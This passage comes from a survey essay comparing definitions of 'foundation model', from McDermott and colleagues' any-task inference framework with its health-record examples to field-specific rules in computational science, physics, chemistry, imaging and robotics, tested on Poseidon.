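where $\text{er}_P(h)$ is the error of rule $h$ on task $P$. The formula takes the lowest error that any rule in the set can reach on each task, then averages over tasks. It resembles the adaptability condition, with $Q$ supplying the weights, except that it averages errors instead of counting successes. The average still limits how many tasks can go badly. If it is 0.02, then tasks with a lowest error of 0.1 or more can make up at most 20% of the environment.

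Since nobody knows $Q$, the learner has to sample some tasks and some examples of each. Baxter proved that if both samples are large enough, the average lowest error on the sampled tasks is a reliable estimate of the average over the whole environment. For a margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the theorem's formula requires at least 130,000 tasks, but far fewer can be enough in practice. Baxter describes an experiment in which a system learned a measure of similarity from 400 Japanese characters and then used it to learn 2,600 new ones.

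McDermott and colleagues keep the distribution over tasks, but their definition drops the requirement of low error.

### Inputs, tasks and labels

The definition uses three spaces: the inputs $\mathcal{X}$, the tasks $\mathcal{T}$ and the labels $\mathcal{Y}$. In a hospital, an input $x$ might be a patient's record up to discharge, a task $t$ might be to predict whether the patient returns within 30 days, and the labels would be "yes" and "no". Each pair of input and task has an unknown true distribution of labels, $\eta(x,t)$, which in this example is the patient's real chance of returning within 30 days.

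McDermott and colleagues identify each task with these true distributions, so two wordings of one question are the same task. Oddly, two different questions can also be the same task if nobody can predict their answers. For example, "Will this fair coin land heads?" and "Will it land tails?" have the same distribution of answers, although their answers always differ.

Their Definition 3.1 states that a foundation model capable of any-task inference over these spaces is a procedure

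$$P: \mathcal{X} \times \mathcal{T} \to \mathcal{P}(\mathcal{Y})$$

where $\mathcal{P}(\mathcal{Y})$ is the set of probability distributions over the labels. For every input and every task in the space, the procedure has to return a distribution over labels. They write "procedure" because the whole system may combine a trained network with ordinary computer code.

McDermott and colleagues use the expression $p(\text{output} \mid \text{input}, \text{task})$ to test whether a model is a foundation model, but the expression is older than their paper. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the 2019 paper that introduced GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues argued that a general system should model this distribution, and that ordinary language is a flexible way to specify the task. They noted that researchers had already formalised modelling that depends on the task in several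 ways.

The best possible procedure always returns $\eta(x,t)$. The best possible model for a single task returns the same thing, so no foundation model can beat it on that task. TabPFN was still able to beat carefully tuned single-task methods, as Hollmann and colleagues reported, because real methods learn from limited data and fall short of $\eta$. McDermott and colleagues conclude that any advantage of foundation models must come from efficiency, ease of learning, flexibility or something similar.

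### Ambiguous descriptions of a task

Users cannot usually give a computer the task itself, only a description of it. A representation $\rho$ turns each task $t$ into a description $r$, which may be a prompt, a query or a set of examples. McDermott and colleagues call a representation complete if $r$ always identifies the task, and degenerate if it reveals nothing about it. Anything in between leaves some error that no model can remove:

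$$\Delta_\rho = h(y \mid x, r) - h(y \mid x, t)$$

Here $h$ is the lowest average loss achievable with the information after the bar, so $\Delta_\rho$ is the extra loss from having the description instead of the task.

In the paper's example, a user describes two different tasks, predicting readmission to hospital within 7 days and within 30 days, as "predict readmission". If the patient returns on day 20, the right answer is "no" for the 7-day task and "yes" for the 30-day task. The paper gives no figures, so suppose that a patient's risk is 10% within 7 days and 20% within 30 days, and that users mean each task equally often.

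The Brier score, one common measure of loss, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who knows the task answers 10% or 20% as appropriate, and has an average loss of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.1 \times 0.9) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.2 \times 0.8) = 0.125$$

A forecaster who sees only "predict readmission" does best by answering 15%, which gives an average loss of 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.1275. The difference, $\Delta_\rho$, is 0.0025. Under log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome, the two averages are about 0.423 and 0.413 nats (units based on the natural logarithm), so $\Delta_\rho$ is about 0.010 nats.

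A model's total error is its excess loss over a forecaster who knows $\eta$. It equals $\Delta_\rho$ plus the error the model could have avoided with the description it received. In this example, a procedure that answers 50% to everything has an avoidable Brier error of $(0.5 - 0.15)^2 = 0.1225$, and adding $\Delta_\rho = 0.0025$ gives a total of 0.125. Better training could remove the avoidable error, but $\Delta_\rho$ would remain until the user wrote a clearer request.

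The loss from ambiguity also depends on how often users mean each task. If nine requests in ten were about 30 days, the best forecast would be 19% and $\Delta_\rho$ would fall to 0.0009. A list of possible tasks would not be enough to calculate this, which is a good reason to include a distribution over them.

### Encoder, model and decoder

Theorem 3.2 states that every procedure that meets the definition can be split into three parts:

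$$P(x,t) = D(f(E(x, r_E)), r_D)$$

The encoder $E$ combines the input with a description of the task, $r_E$. The model $f$ then makes a prediction on a single "universal task", which is the same whatever the user asked. The decoder $D$ turns that prediction into an answer, using a second description, $r_D$, if needed.

The theorem holds by construction. In the proof, the encoder passes the input and task along unchanged, $f$ is the whole original procedure, and the decoder returns whatever it receives. Any function can be split this way, so the theorem is not specific to foundation models, and McDermott and colleagues call the proof trivial. The split is still a convenient way to compare systems that look very different.

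This definition is most informative for models that simulate patients' futures. ETHOS, the model in *Foundation model of electronic medical records for adaptive risk estimation*, continues a patient's record event by event, much as a language model continues a text. Its universal task is to forecast what happens to the patient next. Only the decoder receives the user's question. It checks each simulated future for the event of interest, and if $M$ of $N$ futures contain the event, the estimated risk is $M/N$.

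*EveryQuery* (Chandak, Kondas and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of the same name that takes the question as part of its input. A query names an event and a period, so a user can ask whether an admission will occur between discharge and 30 days later. This removes the ambiguity in the readmission example. The model returns a probability directly. All five of the paper's authors also worked on the definition.

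Multi-task models such as MOTOR, another health-record model, predict a fixed list of outcomes that the developers chose before training. The user picks one from the list.

| Type of model | How the user states the task | Universal task | Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted language model | Written prompt | Continue the text | Extracts the answer from the text, if necessary |
| ETHOS | Rule for checking a simulated future | Forecast the patient's future | Counts the futures that contain the event |
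| EveryQuery | Structured query | Answer the query | Returns the prediction unchanged |
| TabPFN | Labelled examples | Predict the label of a new row | Returns the prediction unchanged |
| Multi-task model | Choice from a fixed list | Predict the chosen outcome | Returns the prediction unchanged |

TabPFN is the least obvious fit, because a user has to supply labelled data, which looks like training. McDermott and colleagues accept it on the grounds that the examples are a description of the task. *From keypoints to classifications*, a study that used TabPFN to screen people for forward head posture, gives the calculation that the network approximates:

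$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) \propto \int p(y \mid x, \phi)\, p(\mathcal{D} \mid \phi)\, p(\phi)\, d\phi$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of examples and $\phi$ is a possible way the data arose. Each $\phi$ gets more weight if it was likely beforehand and explains the examples well.

In the readmission case, the user can supply labelled examples instead of a written request. Suppose that every patient has the same two risks, and that the user supplies one past patient with the label "yes". That label is twice as likely under the 30-day task, so the chance that the user means 30 days rises from one half to two thirds, and the best forecast rises from 15% to 16.7%. But most patients have the label "no", which is only weak evidence for the 7-day task. On average, one example lowers $\Delta_\rho$ only from 0.0025 to 0.00245, whereas the words "within 30 days" would lower it to zero. More examples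 help, and *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) develops a theory of how errors shrink as the prompt gets longer and pretraining increases.

### Sources of error

Theorem 4.11 divides a procedure's total error into eight terms:

$$\text{Err}(P) = \Delta_\rho + (\Delta_u + \Delta_d^u + \Delta_D^u) + (\Phi_f + \Phi_d + \Phi_D) + B$$

The first term is the error caused by an ambiguous description. The next three are design errors, which would remain even if the model did the universal task perfectly. For a health-record simulator, $\Delta_u$ would be positive if the simulated futures stopped after 14 days, since they could not settle a question about day 30. $\Delta_d^u$ would be positive if the rule for reading them were wrong, for example if it counted planned visits that the task excludes. $\Delta_D^u$ is the error from approximating the result, for example by counting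 a limited number of futures.

This last source of error can be large. *Sequence Composition in EHR Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) evaluates its models with 20 simulated futures per patient, so if all 20 finish, the estimated risk is always a multiple of 5%. Even with a perfect simulator, a patient with a 10% risk would get an estimate of zero about 12% of the time. Using 20 futures adds an average of 0.00625 to the Brier score across the two readmission tasks, two and a half times as much as the ambiguous request adds. Using 100 futures, as ETHOS does, adds only 0.00125.

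The three $\Phi$ terms measure how much the design errors change when an imperfect model replaces the perfect one. $B$ accounts for interactions between the decoder's errors and the rest. All four terms can be negative. For example, suppose the true risk is 10%, a flawed model would give 15% with exact decoding, and the decoder wrongly subtracts 5 points. The final forecast is exactly right. In the theorem, the decoder and the flawed model each contribute 0.0025, and $B$ is −0.005, which cancels both.

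The sum is correct because McDermott and colleagues defined its terms to make it so. Each $\Phi$ is the difference between an error with the real model and the same error with the perfect one, and $B$ is what remains. They concede that the theorem "does not precisely tell us anything distinct from the generic expression of error". It is useful in practice because developers can examine the design errors before they train anything. Of the individual terms, only $\Delta_\rho$ gives a general minimum for the total error.

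A later result has more content. If the design errors are zero, the decoder is exact and log loss is the measure throughout, then

$$\text{Err}(P) \leq \Delta_\rho + \varepsilon_f$$

where $\varepsilon_f$ is the model's error on the universal task. This follows from the data-processing inequality, an established result by which applying the same rule to two forecasts cannot make them more different. In this case, a developer who improves the model on the universal task also lowers the limit on its error across all the other tasks.

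McDermott and colleagues give two recipes for building such models. Both assume that the developer can observe something in the training data, such as a patient's later record, from which a known rule computes the answer to every task. The generative recipe trains a model to predict the later record, then applies the rule to the prediction, as ETHOS does. The task-conditioned recipe invents many tasks, uses the rule to work out their answers, and trains a model to predict those answers directly, as EveryQuery does.

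The proofs that both recipes avoid the first two design errors depend mostly on the assumption about the rule. In practice, a generative model can answer any question whose answer can be determined from the simulated record, including questions nobody planned for, but it must also model details that may not matter for any of them. A task-conditioned model needs no simulation, and EveryQuery used about 582 times less computation per query than a simulator that Chandak and colleagues trained for comparison. But task-conditioned models are trained on invented tasks, which may differ from those that users later ask about.

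### Problems with the definition

The definition sets no conditions on training, so it requires neither broad data nor self-supervision. McDermott and colleagues argue that foundation models are distinguished by how people can use them, and that terms such as "self-supervised" already describe how developers train them. The definition therefore avoids the problem of measuring breadth, and it includes TabPFN without any argument over its artificial tables. It also includes systems with no common base. A hospital could train 100 separate models for 100 outcomes and write a line of code that selects the right one. Together, the models would count as one foundation model over those 100 tasks, because they return a prediction for every patient and every outcome on the list.

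There is no minimum level of performance either, so a program that answers 50% to every question about every patient qualifies. McDermott and colleagues defend this by treating any-task inference as a claim about operation, which requires a way to get a prediction for every task but does not require the predictions to be good. This distinction is reasonable, but it means that users can't tell from the label whether a model is any good. Chandak and colleagues measured EveryQuery by the chance that it ranks a patient who has the event above one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For outpatients at a large medical center, it scored 0.921 on death within a year but only 0.543 on another outpatient visit within a year, and both tasks count equally under the definition.

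The definition also does not require answers to related tasks to be consistent. A patient's risk of readmission within 30 days cannot be lower than the risk within 7 days, but a procedure that gave 10% for 30 days and 20% for 7 days would still qualify. Chandak and colleagues checked EveryQuery for this mistake across a series of time periods. Its predicted risks rose with the length of the period for 98.5% of patient-event combinations in one dataset and 87.5% in another.

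A definition could demand good performance and remain mathematically workable. In *Panprediction*, Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2025) study models for minimising many measures of loss on many downstream tasks. They prove that, under mild assumptions, doing so for infinitely many losses and tasks can require no more data than minimising one loss on one task. It is less clear what standard of performance should apply across tasks. McDermott and colleagues show that comparing tasks raises the same difficulties as comparing demographic groups in research on algorithmic fairness. Suppose an imperfect model predicts both death and readmission, and one is more common than the other. A score of 15% cannot mean the same risk on both tasks if the scores also have the same distribution on both, among patients who have the predicted event and among those who do not.

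The definition sets no minimum size for the task space, so any spam filter that returns a probability is a foundation model for its single task. To address this, McDermott and colleagues propose stating the task space with every claim. This is good advice, but it removes "a wide range" from the definition and leaves readers to judge whether the stated range is wide. For example, a multi-task model qualifies over its own list of outcomes, even though it cannot do anything outside that list. They also prefer "any-task" to "zero-shot" because developers can train a model on every task in a finite list, in which case no task is new to the model when a user asks for it.

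The definition also does not require a model to work outside its own domain, because McDermott and colleagues regard that as a separate problem with its own name. Most health-record models would not qualify otherwise. Chandak and colleagues explain that such models depend on one institution's medical codes and cannot be used on another's data without extra work. *Universal Algorithm-Implicit Learning* (2026) is more ambitious and formally defines a universal learner as one that works across different kinds of input, label and task. It also criticises earlier work for using "universal" and "general-purpose" inconsistently, often without defining them.

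The exclusion of BERT is harder to accept, since Bommasani and colleagues named it first among their examples. McDermott and colleagues assume that the most important part of the Stanford definition is usefulness for many tasks with little data, and they see immediate prediction without fine-tuning as the best modern form of this. GPT-3 meets that standard, and so does CLIP if the task is given as a list of category names, but BERT does not as people normally use it.

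But this may reflect how BERT is usually used more than what such networks can do. In *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners*, Samuel (2024) got DeBERTa, a later model of the same type, to perform generative tasks from prompts without further training or any change to its architecture. It did better than GPT-style models on some kinds of task and worse on others. Under Definition 3.1, a network like this qualifies once somebody writes a suitable procedure around it, even though its parameters stay the same.

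The formula does not exclude fine-tuning. Once a set of labelled examples counts as a task description, as it must for TabPFN, one can write a procedure that takes the examples and a new input, fine-tunes a copy of BERT on the examples, and returns a prediction. This procedure is a function from inputs and task descriptions to distributions over labels, which is all that the formula requires. The condition "no additional training" appears in the surrounding text but not in the formula itself. Adding a rule that the parameters must stay fixed would exclude the BERT procedure but not the nearest-neighbour method, which gives a new input the most common label among the most similar examples. That method has no trained parameters, and nobody considers it a foundation model.

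McDermott and colleagues are inconsistent about whether they are defining all foundation models or only some. They introduce their class as a subset of foundation models, but later equate any-task inference with being a foundation model. If their definition is meant to cover all foundation models, it excludes BERT, at least as they intend it. The class they define is not strictly a subset of the Stanford class either, because it includes the program that always answers 50%, which is not trained on any data.

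## Working definitions in scientific fields

McDermott and colleagues, whose main examples come from health records, dropped the Stanford conditions on training. Researchers in other sciences have mostly kept the Stanford wording and added rules for deciding which models qualify. Anyone reviewing the literature needs such a rule to choose which papers to include, and readers need one to know what a new model's developers are claiming. The rules differ enough that a model can satisfy one and fail another.

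### A strict rule for computational science

Computational scientists simulate physical systems, such as air flowing over a wing, usually by solving partial differential equations (PDEs), which describe how quantities vary over space and time. In *Defining Foundation Models for Computational Science*, Youngsoo Choi of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and eleven co-authors complain that more and more researchers call their models foundation models, "often without sufficient justification". They think this dilutes the term, confuses comparisons between models and weakens scientific rigour. The term is used loosely in other fields too. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* lists TabNet among eight tabular foundation models, yet notes that TabNet does not support the same pretraining and transfer as the transformer-based ones.

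Choi and colleagues propose that a foundation model must learn from a broad range of applications or physical systems and then generalise to new scientific problems (solids as well as fluids), new shapes and meshes, new tasks (such as inferring a hidden cause from measurements, as well as simulating forwards) and new physical conditions. Developers may fine-tune the model lightly, but they may not retrain it from scratch or change its structure. The definition does not mention self-supervision or set a minimum size. Read literally, the ban on structural change would disqualify BERT, which gets a new output layer for every task.

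Their model of generality is the finite element method, a standard technique in engineering. It divides an object into small pieces, approximates the solution on each piece with a simple polynomial, and joins the pieces so that the whole satisfies the governing equation as closely as possible. Engineers can use the same software for different problems by changing the geometry, material properties and boundary conditions. Mathematicians have worked out how large the errors can be. The method is not a foundation model, because it doesn't learn from data. It is also a slightly unfair standard, because much of its generality comes from its users, who supply the governing equation.

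Choi and colleagues then explain why several well-known models fall short. Two of them are neural operators, networks that learn to turn one function (such as the forces on an object) into another (such as how it deforms):

- DeepONet. One team used these networks to speed up an existing solver for scattered waves and called them foundation models because they worked for obstacles of different shapes. Choi and colleagues object that the networks do only this job and cannot replace the solver.
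- Fourier neural operators. Another team pretrained one on three types of equation and showed that it transferred between them. Choi and colleagues give the team credit for this, but object that adaptation was still expensive and that all three equations belong to one class, the linear elliptic PDEs.
- Poseidon, a transformer for PDEs. They write that it lacks demonstrations of reuse across tasks, boundary conditions or differently connected domains.

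The objection to Poseidon is the weakest of the three. The citation for it is a benchmark by Rabeh and colleagues on flow around complex shapes, not the paper that introduced Poseidon. The longer discussion that follows is about steady flows from that benchmark.

Choi and colleagues also go beyond their written rule when they assess models. They list respect for physical laws and mathematical guarantees as desirable but not required, yet they repeatedly mark models down for lacking them. Their scorecard mixes required and desirable properties, and the only entry that meets every criterion is their own proposal, a data-driven finite element method that replaces the usual polynomials with functions learned from small simulations. They describe it as a framework, not a single method, whereas its competitors are mostly particular trained models. In their one test across types of equation, they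 trained a network on two equations and tested it on the same two with new settings, and the average errors were about 6% and 1%. The result is promising but does not show transfer to an equation outside the network's training.

The paper presents the definition as a starting point and asks whether a model restricted to fluids could qualify if it generalised well enough within that field. The definition's wording suggests that it could not, so the question reopens the main point the definition was meant to settle.

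### Improvement over training from scratch

*Foundation models for high-energy physics*, by Anna Hallin of the University of Hamburg, offers particle physicists a much more permissive definition with three conditions. The developers must have pretrained the model on a large amount of data, explicitly intending to create an internal representation that other tasks can build on. They must have fine-tuned it for a different downstream task, which can be the same type of task on another dataset. The fine-tuned model must also perform better than the same model without the pretrained representation.

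Hallin does not require a foundation model to be trained by self-supervision, handle several kinds of data or work from few examples. Dropping the self-supervision requirement makes sense in particle physics because accurate simulations of particle collisions provide labelled data, which makes supervised training possible on a very large scale.

OmniJet-α, a model for jets (the sprays of particles that collisions produce), qualifies under this rule. Its developers converted each jet into a sequence of tokens and trained a small GPT-like network to predict the next one. The network can then generate jets without further training. After fine-tuning, it also classified jets better than the same network trained from random starting values, especially when there were few labelled examples. Researchers later used the same design to simulate showers of particles in a detector, but they trained new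 parameters because they did not expect anything learned from jets to carry over. That work reused the architecture but not the pretrained model, so it would not count towards the third condition.

The condition about intention has little effect in practice. Hallin includes the Particle Transformer, although its developers aimed only to improve classification. The comparison with and without pretraining decides most cases, and a small gain on one extra dataset is enough to pass.

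Chemists have proposed a harder comparison, against specialised models trained from scratch. In *Foundation Models for Atomistic Simulation of Chemistry and Materials*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2025) discuss machine-learned interatomic potentials, which predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them. (The first author, Eric Yuan of Berkeley, is not the Yuan who wrote the category-theory paper.) They expect a foundation model to improve predictably as its size, data and computation grow and, once fine-tuned, to beat the specialised models on a broad range of tasks.

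On these grounds, Yuan and colleagues deny the label to MACE-MP-0, which its developers had presented as a foundation model for materials chemistry. It was trained on more than 150,000 crystal structures to reproduce the energies and forces given by PBE, a standard approximation in quantum chemistry. Yuan and colleagues call it "an excellent universal PBE potential", meaning that it covers many materials but does one specific job. Choi and colleagues judge the model more favourably, even though their written rule is stricter in other ways. They write that it satisfies many of the core criteria because other researchers can use it without retraining for solids, liquids, gases and catalysts, but they fault it for being limited to atomistic simulation.

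Much of this disagreement is again about how to count tasks. Predicting forces can be counted as one task, or as two if the predictions are used to simulate both a liquid and a catalyst.

The field had not settled on a definition by mid-2026. In *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models*, Creed, Rein and colleagues (2026) make the minimal definition their first question. They take five characteristics from the Stanford report (expressivity, scalability, memorization, multimodality and compositionality), none of which appears in its one-sentence definition, and reinterpret them for atoms. Multimodality, for example, becomes the ability to learn from calculations of differing accuracy. Compositionality becomes the ability to describe a long polymer after seeing only the surroundings of atoms in its building blocks. Creed and colleagues conclude that current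 models have different subsets of the five, and they doubt that every potential needs to be truly foundational. The list is useful for planning research, but it can't be used to decide whether a particular model qualifies, because it doesn't specify how much of each characteristic a model needs.

The choice of comparison matters most where pretraining helps only a little. In *How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?*, Karaouli, Coquenet and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned time series foundation models on real data the models had not seen before. The models did not consistently outperform smaller, dedicated ones by enough to justify their extra parameters and memory. Such a model could still pass Hallin's test, which compares it with its own unpretrained version, but it would be unlikely to pass the chemists' test.

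### Definitions that select papers and models

Two reviews applied a definition to a large body of work, so it is possible to see what each definition let in.

*Brain Imaging Foundation Models, Are We There Yet?*, by Salah Ghamizi and four colleagues, sets three criteria for a foundation model. The model must be trained on broad data (two imaging methods, organs or brain diseases), use self-supervised or unsupervised learning, and have been shown to work on specialised tasks after fine-tuning. The paper also cites a US bill's minimum of one billion parameters but leaves it out of its own criteria. In February 2025, Ghamizi and colleagues searched three databases for brain-imaging papers with terms such as "foundation model" or "large vision model" in the title or abstract.

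Ghamizi and colleagues read 82 of the papers in full. They excluded 19 that did not present a new model meeting the definition and 29 that had no test on brain images, which left 34. Earlier surveys and the papers' own references supplied another 52, which made 86 models in all. They also catalogued 161 datasets. The 19 rejections, 23% of the papers read in full, give some support to the complaint about unjustified labels, but the search also picked up papers on "large models" that may never have used the label.

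The review applied its criterion of self-supervision loosely. Only about half of the 86 brain-imaging models used contrastive or masked learning, the two main self-supervised methods in the review, and few used any other such method. Developers trained 41% of the models from scratch and adapted the rest from existing models, in many cases CLIP or SAM, Meta's general model for outlining objects in images. The Stanford wording does not forbid such adaptations, but they blur the line between a new foundation model and a downstream use of an old one.

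To measure how often scientists use foundation models, *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines a foundation model as a pretrained model that takes substantial investment in data, computation and expertise to develop, but that people can efficiently adapt and reuse for a wide range of tasks. Unlike the Stanford wording, which does not mention cost, this definition requires a large investment. It also drops the requirement that the data be broad.

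The researchers began with 2,100 systems from a catalogue by the research group Epoch AI and kept 1,629. They then found 522,248 papers that cite these models. They used a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to classify about 1.4 million citations, based on the surrounding sentences, by whether the scientists had only mentioned the cited model, used it unchanged or customised it. They checked samples by hand and corrected their totals for false positives. Counting citations alone, without separating mention from use, would have overstated adoption over the previous five years by 160%.

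Trišović and colleagues found that the share of publications that used or customised a foundation model rose from 0.06% in 2016 to 1.5% in 2024. The share was highest in linguistics (38%) and computer science (19%). Vision models made up 62% of adoption over the whole period and language models 25%. Since 2019, 78% of the adopted models have had parameters that anyone can download. In 2015 the average model that scientists used was 5.4 times larger than the average new model, but by 2024 the average new model was 6.9 times larger than the average one in use.

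Papers that used larger models tended to appear in higher-impact journals and attract more citations. Trišović and colleagues present this only as suggestive evidence that small models hold scientists back. Their caution is appropriate, because well-funded groups may both publish in better journals and afford larger models. Their sample also consists mostly of English-language papers and misses papers that used a model without citing it.

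Several of these findings depend on the definition. Trišović and colleagues included AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. They excluded the original transformer because they found no sign that anyone had released or used it as a pretrained model. A study that followed the Stanford history, which starts with BERT, would have had nothing to count in 2015. AlexNet and two other image classifiers, VGG and ResNet, account for much of the early adoption. Requiring self-supervision would have excluded all three and probably reduced the lead of vision models.

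The high-cost condition is also odd because an identical model trained for a hundredth of the price might not qualify. TabPFN, which its developers trained on consumer hardware, may already be too cheap to qualify.

### Tasks, inputs and outputs

Some fields have changed what "a wide range of downstream tasks" means. Language models can take on different kinds of task, whereas time-series models extend to "new time series rather than new problem types", according to *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025). On this reading, forecasting electricity demand and forecasting hospital admissions are two tasks, although the model does the same thing in both. Hallin's approach also accepts a new dataset as a new task.

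Roboticists have added conditions on a model's inputs and outputs. In *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control*, Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2026) require a "generalist core", meaning that people can adapt the model to different tasks or robots with little engineering. The model must also take in several kinds of signal, such as camera images and joint positions, and produce flexible outputs, such as movements or plans. Other researchers had accepted "single-purpose" robotic foundation models that only perceive or only control, but Kube and colleagues exclude these as specialised components. They do not require language, so a model that takes its goal from an image can qualify.

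Such requirements make sense for a machine that has to act on what it sees, but they would not transfer well to other fields. GPT-3, for example, would fail them because it reads and writes only text. Meeting them also does not guarantee a useful robot. Kube and colleagues assessed 324 models against 149 criteria for industrial use, and even the best model met only a fraction of the criteria.

Researchers in Earth observation have changed the Stanford definition less. *Scalable and Trustworthy Earth Observation Foundation Models* (2026) keeps its conditions and names weakly supervised learning, which uses imprecise or indirect labels, as a usual alternative to self-supervision. It mainly warns against treating these models as larger versions of ordinary vision models. Satellite images record physical quantities at known places, and a model pretrained on web photographs may recognise shapes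 without capturing how much light leaves the surface of a lake. Broad training data may therefore still not be relevant to Earth observation.

### The rules applied to one model

The table sets out the six most developed rules. None of them gives a figure for scale.

| Rule | Training data | Self-supervision | Scale | Adaptation | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, computational science | Broad range of applications or physical systems | Not required | No minimum | To new problems, shapes, tasks and conditions, with no change of structure | Strong performance in all four directions |
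| Hallin, particle physics | Large amount | Not required | Large dataset, no figure | Fine-tuning for another task or dataset | Better result than without pretraining |
| Ghamizi and colleagues, brain imaging | Two imaging methods, organs or brain diseases | Required on paper | Very large dataset, no figure | Fine-tuning for specialised tasks | Tests on downstream tasks |
| Trišović and colleagues, all sciences | Costly to assemble | Not required | Substantial investment, no figure | Efficient reuse for a wide range of tasks | Release or verifiable use as a pretrained model |
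| Yuan and colleagues, atomistic simulation | Large and diverse | Usual | Predictable gains from size, data and computation | Fine-tuning for a broad range of tasks | Better results than specialised models trained from scratch |
| Kube and colleagues, robotics | Extensive and varied | Usual | No minimum | To new tasks or robots with little engineering | Generalist core, several kinds of input, flexible output |

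Poseidon is a good test case because its pretraining was narrow and its later uses were varied. According to *Out-of-distribution transfer of PDE foundation models to material dynamics under extreme loading* (2026), it was pretrained on about 80,000 simulated flows, each obeying either the incompressible Navier–Stokes or the compressible Euler equations. Its developers, Herde and colleagues, then fine-tuned it on 15 other tasks. Some added physics such as gravity, and others involved different classes of equation, including those for waves and for steady flow around an airfoil. The rules from other fields have to be adapted somewhat to apply to Poseidon, so the verdicts below concern the rules' form and not their subject matter.

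Poseidon passes Hallin's test, since Herde and colleagues report that it beat the baselines by a wide margin across the 15 tasks. It probably also passes the chemists' test, because it improved with more data and a larger network. This is a better result than MACE-MP-0's, although MACE-MP-0 covers much of the periodic table and Poseidon was trained only on fluids.

Taken literally, the brain-imaging rule excludes Poseidon, which was not trained on scans. Poseidon meets the rule if "two imaging methods" is changed to "two sets of equations". Its training also resembles self-supervision, since the later states it learns to predict are already in the simulations. It is unclear whether Poseidon meets the economic definition. Reuse is easy to show, because another team has adapted Poseidon to forecast weather on Mars, but the versions with 21 million and 158 million parameters are small, and nobody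 has said how much investment is "substantial". The robotics rule excludes Poseidon because the model always takes the same four quantities (density, pressure and two components of velocity) on a flat grid, and if an equation lacks one of them, the user sets it to zero.

Poseidon also fails the rule for computational science, because it learned only from fluids and works only in two dimensions. These are better grounds for excluding it than the reasons Choi and colleagues give. All of its pretraining used periodic boundaries, where whatever leaves one side of the grid re-enters on the other, but several of the 15 tasks used different boundaries, and *PDE foundation models are skillful AI weather emulators for the Martian atmosphere* (2026) cites the model's success with them as one of the original findings.

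The ban on structural change is also a problem because whether an extra input counts as a structural change could affect how well a model appears to generalise. *AOT-POT* (2026) reports errors of about 17% and 12% on two wave problems for the larger of its model's two versions. When the model was also given the wave speed as an input, as Poseidon's designers intended for such problems, the errors fell to about 6% and 9%.

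*POSEIDON* (2024) describes a model whose tasks are varied enough, for a PDE solver, to fit the original Stanford wording, but its pretraining data covers only two sets of fluid equations and may not count as "broad data". Herde and colleagues say the pretraining covers "a very small set of PDEs" and call the model's ability to generalise from it surprising. They still call it a foundation model, which suggests that they consider adaptability more important than the breadth of the data.

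## Why no formal definition has been accepted

Even a paper that promises a formal definition may not give one in the mathematical sense. *Defining Foundation Models for Computational Science* uses the phrase "formal definition" for a rule in ordinary English, with no test of whether a model's training data are "broad" or its generalisation is "wide". Choi's group, McDermott's group and Anderljung's group each describe part of the difficulty, but none of them sets out to explain why no formal definition has won acceptance. The most plausible explanation has five premises:

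1. The Stanford wording leaves several quantities open, and no theory supplies their values.
2. Part of the concept is a role in research and industry, which nobody can read off a model's parameters.
3. The mathematical accounts so far disagree about which models belong.
4. Theorists can prove results about pretraining without defining the class.
5. The label brings prestige, which rewards loose use.

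Each premise draws on published work, but combining them is an inference, as are the replies to objections where no author is named. Even if all five premises are true, a formal definition is still possible, but they would explain why people who propose one have trouble persuading others to adopt it.

### Open quantities

Anyone who formalises the Stanford wording has to choose the tasks, their weights, the adaptation budget and the required level of success. Anderljung and colleagues found breadth of data similarly "hard to define precisely". Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) show in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that the tasks that have come up so far can't settle the weights without a further assumption.

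The no-free-lunch argument can be applied to whole tasks. If a learner has seen several complete tasks and has to guess the next, every possible next task fits the earlier ones equally well. This argument about prediction also applies to definitions. A record of past tasks supports a particular weighting of tasks only if we already assume that some future tasks are likelier than others. Everyone reasonably assumes this, but a radiologist and a particle physicist will disagree about which tasks are likelier.

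Some researchers stipulate the values. Hallin notes in *Foundation models for high-energy physics* that "views differ" on what a model must be able to do, then reads the Stanford wording "generously" for the review. *Brain Imaging Foundation Models, Are We There Yet?* also clarifies the wording to set the scope of one review. This works well for a review, but a stipulation applies only to people who accept it, and a particle physicist has no reason to accept a rule about organs and imaging methods.

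PAC learnability avoids a similar problem by requiring success for every value of the permitted error and the permitted chance of failure, instead of fixing either value. A definition of "foundation model" can't do the same, because no model could succeed on every task, at every level of quality, with every budget, however small.

A definition can also leave the values for users to state. McDermott and colleagues do this for the task space, so a model is a foundation model only relative to a stated set of tasks. But they consider it reasonable to use the name for models trained on explicit sets of tasks if the task space is "sufficiently broad", or if there is a procedure for translating other tasks into it. They don't specify how broad is sufficient, which leaves the vagueness in the decision about when to use the label rather than in the definition.

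### A role in research and industry

Bommasani and colleagues write that foundation models are "distinctive in their sociological impact", and that the word "foundation" "specifies the role these models play", which depends on what people do with them. Baxter and Germani (2026) go further in *Foundational values for foundation models*, a paper on medical imaging research. (John Baxter is not the Jonathan Baxter who introduced distributions of tasks.) On their account, a model pretrained to predict the next word would not count as a foundation model if researchers evaluated it only on that task, but would count if people applied it to other tasks. The parameters could be identical in both cases, so no condition on the parameters alone can distinguish them.

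A formal definition can leave the role out, as the one-sentence Stanford definition does, but it then includes models that never had such a role, such as a copy of BERT that nobody uses. Some researchers won't accept this. Trišović and colleagues, for example, left the original transformer out of their study for this reason.

A model's role can also be defined mathematically. One could count the systems built on each model and call it a foundation model once the count passes some number, much as network scientists identify hubs. Someone would have to choose that number too, and a model's status would change with its popularity, but the definition would still be exact. The role therefore explains some of the disagreement over what a definition should cover, but it is a weak reason to expect formalisation to fail.

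### Which models the formal accounts include

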